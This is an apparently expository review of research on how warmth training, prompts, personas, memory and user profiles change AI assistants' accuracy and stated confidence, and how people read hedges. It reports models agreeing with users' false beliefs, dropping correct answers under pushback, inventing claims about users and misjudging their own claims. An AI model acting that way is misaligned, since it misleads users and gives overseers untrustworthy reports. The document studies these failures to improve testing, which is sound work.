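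The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared them with the original models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models' (the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points). The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they're right.

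To test for other causes, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point gap to 7.0.

They excluded replies in which a model claimed not to know, except in the conspiracy test, so their results don't show how warmth affects abstention. They didn't measure hedging either. Warm answers may sometimes sound less sure and still be more misleading. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". A decisiveness rating could count that as lower confidence, even though the user gets no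 warning that the claim is false.

### A reply to the warmth study

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study lacked an important comparison. Training a model on any new set of conversations can make it worse at other tasks, so they also trained models on the original replies, with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations and three small models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three question sets that both groups used.

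| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen, neutral | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Across the nine pairs, the average loss was 6.3 points with neutral training and 5.9 with warm training, so the training itself seems to have caused the loss in these models.

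This doesn't settle the matter for larger models. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-style comparison used GPT-4o and two models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. Small models may be more fragile. The smallest model in the *Nature* study was the only one to lose general knowledge during warmth training. On the other hand, a cold style might improve accuracy and so hide some damage from the training. Neither group trained the larger models on neutral replies, which would be the most useful comparison.

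A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original worry. They trained the same models on questions that more closely resembled the tests. The warm version of Llama now lost nothing on trivia or misconceptions, but its score on an honesty test called MASK fell from 50% to 27%. MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The warm versions of the other two models lost 9 and 13 points.

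Models trained to vary their tone by task, and to be warm only for emotional support, did better than the warm versions on MASK in all three cases. The evidence is limited because the test has only 125 questions and this experiment had no neutral version. But it fits the finding about false beliefs, since a model can keep its knowledge and still defer to the user. Developers who train a model for warmth should therefore test it on questions that include a user's mistake as well as on questions that don't.

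### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Most users and many developers can make a model warmer only by prompting it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by giving three models a system prompt asking them to behave like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The losses were smaller and less consistent than when models were trained to be warm. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when the user had stated a false belief.

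Shi and colleagues gave similar instructions to GPT-4o-mini, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Some of that drop may come from the marking, which checked for a match with a reference answer and could have missed correct answers in chatty replies. With the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths rose from 39% to 65%, while its score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. The researchers think the detailed prompt may have helped Llama work through the maths problems. A developer can't assume that a warmth prompt will have the same effect on different models, or even on one model across different subjects.

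GPT-4o-mini did better with a more selective prompt from Shi and colleagues, which asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones. It got its best TriviaQA score of all the prompts they tried, and its maths score stayed within about a point of the baseline. A user could adapt this as "Be kind when I'm upset, but answer factual questions directly, and tell me when I'm wrong." Asking to be told when they're wrong may have little effect, since even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user in 89% of cases on a separate sycophancy test.

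### The tone of the user's message

The user's phrasing also affects the answer. In another part of Phare, Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or confidently ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models were clearly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%.

The three Claude models showed no clear effect from the user's confidence, but all three did worse when the prompt asked for short answers. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern, so testers need to check both settings.

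*Tone Matters* (2026) tested three small models that answer questions about images, using prompts at five levels of insistence. The models hedged their false answers at the first level but asserted them at the second. At the highest level, two still made strong false claims, while the third, MiniCPM-V 2.6, became more careful. A firm tone can evidently remove hedges, but more pressure doesn't always remove more of them.

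Politeness has no consistent effect on accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) compared four models on questions with a single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with a neutral tone, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate tones. The suggested explanation, still a conjecture, is that different phrasings trigger different ways of reasoning.

An emotional message can also stop a model from answering. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to ordinary questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis-support resources instead of an answer.

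### Roles and personas

Ulmer and colleagues tested how the relationship between speaker and listener affects expressed confidence. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and changed only the situation. In different versions, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch.

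In the neutral version, most models expressed confidence only in words or only in numbers, or not at all. When playing citizens addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. How well their stated confidence matched their accuracy also varied greatly across situations. The models' knowledge was the same throughout, so the role alone changed how sure they sounded.

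Training text is a likely explanation. Ulmer and colleagues found that "100%" is especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty, while "50%" is more common in books and Reddit comments than in research papers. Expressions that were common in the texts they examined also tended to be common in the models' answers. Giving a model a role may therefore lead it to write as people in that role usually do. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, so a system prompt such as "You are a junior assistant to a senior partner" might add hedges that reflect rank instead of doubt.

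Personas can change a model's manner. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave cold and sarcastic personas to models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The cold persona reduced empathic language in all three, and the sarcastic one increased negative emotion and inappropriate remarks. These measures don't show whether the personas also changed how much the models hedged.

Many developers start a prompt with a line such as "You are an expert." Phare used a similar line, "You are an expert at answering questions", in both its neutral and brief prompts, so its published comparison can't isolate the line's effect. An expert role could plausibly make a model sound more certain, because experts in its training text often do, or more careful, because good experts qualify their claims. A developer who wants only an expert's vocabulary could ask for that: "Use the terms a cardiologist would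 use, but don't sound more certain than you are."

### Removing warnings but keeping doubts

Banning caveats is the most direct way to raise expressed confidence by accident, because a model may drop real doubts along with the stock warnings. Mistral AI's sample instruction bans caveats except on medical, legal and financial questions.

A useful hedge identifies which part of an answer is uncertain, as in "I'm not sure about the year". A boilerplate warning such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes" is equally true of every answer, so it can't help a user decide which ones to check. A third kind of caveat states a condition, such as "this rule applies in England but not in Scotland". This caveat doesn't express doubt, but without it the answer may be wrong for some users.

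| Sentence in a reply | Kind | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm an AI and can make mistakes." | Boilerplate | No |
| "Always consult a professional." | Boilerplate | Usually not |
| "See a doctor today, because this kind of chest pain can be an emergency." | Specific advice | Yes |
| "It was probably 1952." | Hedge | Yes |
| "This applies only if you live in England." | Condition | Yes |

One of Ibrahim and colleagues' sample answers mixes two of these kinds. A warm version of Qwen-32B suggested that a patient might have bipolar disorder and added that only a doctor or mental health professional could diagnose it. That warning would fit any diagnosis. The answer also used "could point to" and "might fit", which look like hedges. They're useful only if the model writes them more often when its diagnosis is doubtful, which we can't tell from one reply.

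A set of marked answers can. Ulmer and colleagues use a statistic called Yule's Y to compare words that express certainty with words that weaken a claim. The same calculation works for unhedged and hedged answers. If $a$ unhedged answers are right and $b$ are wrong, and $c$ hedged answers are right and $d$ are wrong, then:

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

(The paper's formula pairs the counts differently, but this standard version fits the paper's description of the scale.) A score of 1 means the assistant hedges all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, 0 means its hedges are unrelated to its errors, and −1 means it hedges all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. In the role experiment, the models' scores ranged from 1 to below 0, which means that at the low end they hedged wrong answers less often than right ones.

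In the invented test from the previous section, the assistant hedged 20 of its 120 right answers and 40 of its 70 wrong ones, which gives a Y of 0.44. If it had hedged half of each, Y would be 0. If it had put the same warning on all 190 answers, Y would be undefined, because there would be no unhedged answers to compare with the hedged ones.

Y can stay the same even when an instruction against caveats makes the assistant hedge far fewer of its errors. Suppose the assistant now hedges only nine answers, two right and seven wrong. Y is still 0.44, but the assistant hedges only seven of its 70 errors, compared with 40 before. A tester should therefore report both Y and the share of wrong answers that are hedged.

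Mistral AI's exception depends on the subject, so it doesn't solve this problem. The assistant may keep boilerplate warnings on medical questions but leave out a real doubt about how much weight a garden deck can hold. A safer instruction would be: "Leave out warnings that would fit any answer, such as reminders that you are an AI. If you're unsure of a particular fact, say which one. Keep any condition that could change the answer, such as a country or a date."

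The instruction can be used for any subject. A user can test it by sorting the caveats in a sample of replies into the kinds in the table. If it works, the boilerplate caveats will disappear and the number of errors that come with a caveat will stay about the same. In Mistral AI's product, an active Skill takes precedence over custom instructions, so the user may need to repeat the wording in the Skill.

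### Style presets in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic say that presets such as ChatGPT's Friendly and Claude's Concise, which Anthropic is phasing out, change how the assistant communicates but not what it knows or can do.

That description can be accurate even if a preset leads to more errors. In the *Nature* study, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics but gave more wrong answers in open conversation. OpenAI has also seen a personality change affect more than style. In 2025 it reversed an update to GPT-4o because of concerns about sycophancy, a case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite.

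None of the experiments in this section tested the companies' own presets. The closest evidence comes from researchers' prompts, which may be much stronger. For example, telling an assistant to act as someone's closest friend probably has a larger effect than choosing "Friendly" from a menu. The experiments can still help decide what to test.

| Setting | Closest experiment | What to test |
|---|---|---|
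| Efficient or Concise | Brevity prompts in Phare | Questions with false premises |
| Friendly, or more warmth | Warmth prompts by Ibrahim and colleagues | Questions in which the user states a mistake |
| Professional or Formal | Cold persona in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (a loose match) | Whether hedges disappear along with friendly language |
| Cynical | Sarcastic persona in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* | Whether sarcasm replaces a clear statement of doubt |

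A test that uses only plain factual questions could miss the main problem, because several of the largest effects appeared only when the question contained a false story or a user's mistaken belief. The test could instead use plain questions for one half and questions containing an error for the other. The tester should change one setting at a time, since picking "Efficient" and also turning up the warmth changes both length and tone.

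Detecting a small effect takes a large test. If a preset raised the error rate from 20% to 27%, about the average effect in the warmth study, a tester would need roughly 570 questions per version to detect the increase reliably. Comparing the two runs question by question usually lowers that number. A 200-question test can reliably detect only larger effects.

It's also best to start a new chat after each change. OpenAI says in one part of its help page that new custom instructions apply immediately to existing chats, and in another that they affect only future chats.

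## How memory and user profiles change what an assistant claims to know

When two people type the same question into an assistant with memory, the model may receive different input for each, because the product adds what it has stored about them. This applies even to a question whose correct answer is the same for everyone, such as what year Rued Langgaard died.

### How stored facts reach the model

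Software saves facts from a user's conversations or has a language model write a summary of them. When the user sends a new message, the software adds some of this saved material to the model's input, and the model generates its reply from the whole input. This kind of memory works like a system prompt that differs for each user, while the model itself stays the same.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways a product can add a user's history to the prompt. It can search past chats for passages that resemble the new question and add those, or it can condense the history into a profile and add that. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) used a simple version of a profile in its experiments. The prompt presented a list of facts as "what you know about the user from past interactions" and told the model to be specific and personalised.

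A model computes its probabilities from everything in its input, so adding even irrelevant text can shift them. Suppose a user who has spent weeks discussing the Danish composer Carl Nielsen, who died in 1931, asks when Langgaard, another Danish composer, died. A search of past chats would probably bring up the ones about Nielsen, and the model might answer "1931".

Memory can also improve an answer. If a user has been asking about the Radetzky March and then asks when Johann Strauss died, they probably mean the father, who wrote it.

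### Right without the profile, wrong with it

*When Personalization Misleads*, from January 2026, defines a personalisation-induced hallucination as a question that a model gets right without the user's information and wrong with it. If $x$ is the question, $u$ is the information about the user and $y^*$ is the right answer, the definition requires both of these:

$$\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x) = y^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x,u) \neq y^*$$

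"Arg max" means the answer with the highest probability. If the model gives 1952 a 70% chance without the Nielsen chats, but gives 1931 a 50% chance and 1952 a 40% chance with them, the chats have caused an error.

The definition doesn't cover changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. If the chats lower the chance of the model answering 1952 from 95% to 55%, this doesn't count as an error, but the model's internal confidence has dropped sharply and its answer should include a hedge. It would be worse for the user if a profile made the model give the wrong year nearly every time, since an unhedged "1931" would then faithfully express its internal confidence.

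To measure these errors, Sun and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions for 500 users, with chat histories from an existing test of long-term memory. Half of the questions are about the user and need the history. The other half are about facts in the world and should get the same answer with or without it. The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of adding the history. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the software searched past chats for relevant passages. The "corrected" columns show the effect of a method the researchers developed to reduce the errors.

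| Model | Factual questions | Factual, corrected | Questions about the user | About the user, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 80% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 79% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | 80% | 39% | 36% |

The factual scores without correction are very low, but two features of the test make them a poor estimate of performance in a real product. The researchers chose factual questions that closely resembled each user's past chats but that the chats couldn't answer, because they expected these to cause the most confusion. They also told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which, taken literally, would mean looking for information about Langgaard's death in a conversation about Nielsen.

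That instruction probably doesn't explain everything. Factual accuracy fell in all three models when the researchers added a larger share of each user's history, so more history seems to reduce accuracy further, at least when the model is instructed to rely on it.

The benchmark is also mainly a test of distraction. Sun and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce a user's misconceptions, but they paired the factual questions with chats on similar subjects, not with chats in which the user had stated a wrong answer. A model that answers "1931" because of the Nielsen chats has mixed up two composers rather than deferred to the user.

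### The proposed cause and correction

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, and adding a user's history changes those numbers. Sun and colleagues suggest that this change overlaps with the part of the representation that carries factual knowledge, so adjusting the model towards the user also moves it away from the right answer.

They support this explanation by comparing the model's last layer with and without the history. The difference was larger for answers that the history had made wrong than for answers that stayed right. This is weak evidence, because a changed answer contains different words from the original, and that alone would probably make the difference larger.

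Their correction gives somewhat better support. A simple classifier uses the model's internal numbers to estimate how likely it is that the history is interfering with a fact. If the estimate is high, the software subtracts the change the history caused. If it is low, the software makes a smaller adjustment that can strengthen or weaken the history's influence. As the table shows, this restored most of the factual accuracy with little loss of performance on questions about the user.

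The classifier's task may be easier than it seems, though, because it could do well just by telling two types of question apart. The researchers trained it on factual questions where the history had made the answer worse and questions about the user where the history had helped. A mixed question, such as "Which of the composers I've been listening to died first?", would be a harder test.

The correction also requires access to the model's internal workings, which users and most developers don't have. A developer can try a cruder version by having the software check whether a question is about the user and leave out the history if it isn't.

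### Simulated learners

Sun and colleagues also studied whether personalised answers would teach people false facts. Two very small language models played a middle-school student, and four larger models acted as teachers. The researchers picked 100 questions that the student couldn't answer alone, let it ask the teacher follow-up questions until it had no more doubts, and then tested it. Students with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than those with ordinary teachers.

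However, the researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and the personalised ones to answer concisely from the chat history. Short answers teach less, and requests for brevity made several models less accurate in Phare, so brevity rather than personalisation may explain some of the 10.5% loss. Adding the correction to the personalised teachers raised the students' scores by 7.0% on average, which suggests that the history accounted for a good part of the loss.

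A simulation can't show whether a human student would notice that an answer about Langgaard kept mentioning Nielsen, or would trust the teacher even more than Xiaoming did. Like the benchmark, this experiment counted wrong answers and didn't measure hedging, so it doesn't show whether a profile makes an assistant sound more or less sure.

### What the assistant doesn't know about the user

An assistant can also know little about the person it is talking to. *The Personalization Mirage*, from August 2026, measured how often models make unfounded claims about a user. The researchers created 150 fictional users and gave each model only three facts about each one. One user was a software engineer at a Seattle startup, had gone rock climbing at the weekend, and had a cat called Pixel that had knocked over a coffee.

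Twelve models then did six tasks for each user. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims from the replies into four groups: restated facts, reasonable inferences from facts, stereotypes, and inventions. For example, "You enjoy rock climbing" restates a fact, "Your apartment has a modern and functional design" is a stereotype about engineers, and "You are looking to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure" is an invention. The researchers counted stereotypes and inventions as unsupported.

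| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

The average across models was 41.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 35.1%, and the small model Qwen3-8B had the highest, 48.7%. A human annotator checked whether 400 of the claims were supported and agreed with the judge on 95% of them.

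These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because several tasks can hardly be done without guessing. The prompt for the first task asked the model to describe what it thought the user's home looked like, and a letter of recommendation has to mention some achievements. The count of unsupported claims also includes hedged ones, such as "Your apartment probably has a modern, functional design," although "probably" gives the user fair warning. The birthday gift task is closer to ordinary use, and more than a quarter of the claims there were still unsupported.

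The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer from the three facts, and which claims were stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may not measure quite the same thing as "unsupported", but the gap is so large that the models could probably recognise many of their guesses and didn't mark them when writing a profile or a letter.

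### Why the models' own checks misled

After each task, the researchers asked the model to sort its own claims into the same four groups. Qwen3-8B rated 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge rated 48.7% of them as unsupported, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 rated 58.2% of its claims as unsupported, the highest share, but the judge's figure was 43.1%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so models that rated fewer of their claims as unsupported tended to have a higher share rated unsupported by the judge.

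The researchers attribute this to the models applying different standards. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini called almost any guess a reasonable inference, while Kimi K2.5 marked its own output strictly. A low figure could therefore result from lenient marking as easily as from careful writing.

The researchers acknowledge that the correlation is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.90 to +0.06. It also depends heavily on two weak models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, it shrinks to about −0.33, which could easily be chance among ten models. It is safer to conclude that a model's report on itself doesn't help when choosing between models.

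The reports were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. For eight of the 12 models, they had at least a 75% chance of ranking a reply with many unsupported claims above one with few. A developer could use them to decide which replies to review or which guesses to keep out of memory.

An assistant's guesses about a user can persist once they are saved to memory. In a small pilot with two fictional users, models updated a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's file grew from about 19 inferred facts to 125. Growth was expected because the prompt told models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, but GPT-5.5 also kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. *The Personalization Mirage* also cites work by Bensal and colleagues, who found that condensing chats into memories can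 preserve a user's misconception and lose the context that clarified it. For example, a user might write, "I always thought Langgaard died in 1950, but I should check." If the product saves only the first half, the model may later treat 1950 as the user's settled view.

### Stated expertise and pushback

A stored profile might include "The user is a scientist". An assistant could reasonably respond with more technical terms and fewer basics, which a scientist may want, but it shouldn't become less willing to correct the user. But models can be sensitive to a user's apparent authority, as Phare found with users who sounded confident.

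University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, tested a related kind of pressure. Their study, presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026, covered up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models got 90% of neutral questions right.

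Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models by disagreeing, claiming to be an expert, or arguing with made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean every model changed every answer.

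If the researchers applied the three kinds of pressure in that order, most of the losses came before anyone claimed to be an expert, so the result is better evidence about the effect of plain disagreement than of claimed expertise. The study also doesn't report this experiment's results separately for each model, so it can't help a user choose between assistants.

Illingworth ran an informal version with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same three kinds of pressure. Only one assistant gave way, and his title suggests it was ChatGPT, after he said he was a scientist. His 27 conversations were just enough to try each combination of assistant, claim and pressure once. A single changed answer could be random variation, so the trial only illustrates what to look for.

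An assistant that abandons a correct answer may have had little internal confidence in it, or may be deferring to the user. Asking the original question several times in new conversations can help distinguish these causes. If the assistant answers correctly every time, deference is more likely.

Unlike pushback, a profile reaches the model before its first answer, and in every conversation. The user may not remember mentioning a profession. To test a profile's effect, a developer could ask a model the same questions, each containing a mistake, with three different profiles: "The user is a climate scientist", "The user is a gardener", and an empty one. The gardener profile is needed as a comparison because any added text can change an answer. If the model corrects the gardener more often than the scientist, the difference is probably due to the stated expertise. The developer should also count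 hedges, since the model might still correct the scientist but less firmly.

### OpenAI's guidance on memories

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section, "Consider context carefully", about how models should use memories, past conversations, files and tool results. Newsroom America describes it as guidance on what models can infer from such material about people's intentions and preferences. On that view, a memory is evidence about what the user wants, but not about unrelated facts, such as when a composer died.

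KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) sets out the main rules in the Model Spec's new section on memory. A model should not use information "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or that the model has misread it. Sun and colleagues' instruction to answer from the chat history is nearly the opposite of this rule.

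Several of the other rules affect how an assistant expresses uncertainty:

- A model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. If a user in a hurry writes "just give me the year", the assistant should still hedge in next week's chat.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, which is the distinction that models so often failed to mark in *The Personalization Mirage*.
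- When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask.
- A preference that it infers from context can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. A written request to flag doubts should therefore survive a memory that the user likes short answers.

That last protection covers only people who have made an explicit request. If expressing uncertainty is still only a guideline, a memory such as "prefers quick, confident answers" could lead the model to drop hedges for a user who never asked it to, and the model would still be following the rules.

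OpenAI also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and that a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. But in Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance, a model should also work that context into its answer "silently or naturally" when possible, and a user who sees no sign of personalisation has no particular reason to ask about it.

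Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are too obvious to help a model in difficult cases. One example in the section on context fits his description. A user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A harder case would be a user whose profile says "cardiologist" but who states a wrong dose.

### Testing with memory on and off

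A user or developer can measure the effect of memory by asking the same questions in three conditions. This is how the comparison would work in ChatGPT:

| Condition | Memory | Custom instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chat | On | On |
| Normal chat with memory switched off | Off | On |
| Temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option | Off | Off |

A difference between the first two conditions suggests an effect of memory, and a difference between the last two suggests an effect of custom instructions or another personal setting. Claude users have to pause memory and remove custom instructions separately.

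The questions should include some about plain facts on subjects the user has never discussed, and some on topics close to past chats, where distraction is most likely. Others should concern a mistake the user made in an earlier conversation. The set should also include a few questions about the user that the assistant can't answer, such as "What colour is my front door?", to which it should reply "I don't know" rather than make up a colour.

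As in any before-and-after test, the tester should compare the answers question by question. Suppose the assistant answers 100 factual questions, with these invented results:

| | Right with memory on | Wrong with memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Right with memory off | 71 | 9 |
| Wrong with memory off | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy falls only from 80% to 76%, but 14 answers have changed. The nine in the top row are possible personalisation-induced errors, and the five in the bottom row are possible improvements. But answers also vary by chance. If memory had no effect, 14 changes would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time. A 12 to 2 split would happen only about 1% of the time, so it would be good evidence that memory was reducing accuracy.

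If an answer changed, the tester can ask that question ten more times in each condition. If the assistant says 1952 nine times out of ten without memory and twice out of ten with it, memory has changed its most likely answer, and the case meets the definition in *When Personalization Misleads*. The tester should also note which wrong answers were hedged. A profile that causes a few more errors is less dangerous if the assistant says "I think" with each one than if it states them flatly.

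Chats held with memory on may become part of the memory and affect later runs of the test. It's best to run the other two conditions first, and to delete the test chats and any new memories before repeating the normal condition. A developer can avoid most of this problem by using fresh accounts, each with a known set of stored facts.

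## What users conclude from an assistant's confidence

A hedge is useful only if the reader notices it and reacts sensibly. Researchers distinguish trust (an attitude towards an assistant) from reliance (what a person does with its answers). Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, records of real conversations show what users typed next but little about what they believed or decided. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answers and control the assistant's wording.

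### How people judge an ordinary answer

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. They could read the model's explanation but couldn't see its internal confidence.

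In one part of the study, 122 people read explanations in the models' default wording. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they rated a right answer above a wrong one was about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information that the explanations left out.

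The overestimate may partly result from how the researchers picked the questions. They chose questions to cover every level of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have been too trusting on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a paragraph of about 100. Trust rose with each step in expressed confidence and with length. But the extra text didn't help people spot errors. They were about equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) and bare statements (0.57). An instruction to be brief might therefore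 lower trust slightly even if the assistant keeps every hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it did, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In those ratings, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because every participant saw wording that was often unrelated to the model's confidence. People who used a consistently faithful assistant might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

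Better-placed trust didn't lead to better decisions, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and a warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

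### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four.

For one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged replies were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

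| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised the share of correct answers by nearly nine percentage points, but people who saw them were less keen to use the AI. The AI was wrong half the time, so it is unsurprising that people without it still did best.

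When Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. The clear difference was in how much people wanted to use the system. The researchers still conclude that first-person hedges work better, because the effects of impersonal ones on agreement and accuracy were too small to rule out chance. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, recommends first-person hedges and cites this study. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

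The first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. People in that group correctly answered about 76% of the questions with a hedged reply and 74% of those with an unhedged one. People who never saw a hedge answered 64% correctly, although the estimates come from separate statistical models. An occasional "I'm not sure" may remind people that the system can be wrong.

### What particular phrases mean to readers

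*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by each of many phrases, in a simulated trivia task:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

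The range is far wider than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, probably because people had little besides the phrase to go on. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "completely sure" is too large to be easily explained that way.

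People may also take a word to mean a different probability than the chatbot used it for. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. In that case, a hedge would make people trust an answer too little, whereas the usual problem is that they trust it too much.

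Some readers pay little attention to the wording. Tao and colleagues paid people to rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100. Some gave 100 to a refusal to answer, although they had been told to give it 0. The researchers kept only the ratings close to the average of the most careful workers, which left 12,762 of 50,000. If everyone had read as carefully as those workers, about two-thirds should have remained. A designer shouldn't assume that everyone will notice a "probably", although users who want an answer for themselves presumably read more closely than people paid to rate sentences.

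### Labels and percentages

A product can also show confidence outside the text of the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and its answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage, sources, or sources plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

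People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62, the same averages as right and wrong answers. The confidence markings were unrelated to correctness, but they changed ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and people gave fairly high ratings even to an answer that gave a drug dose five times too large.

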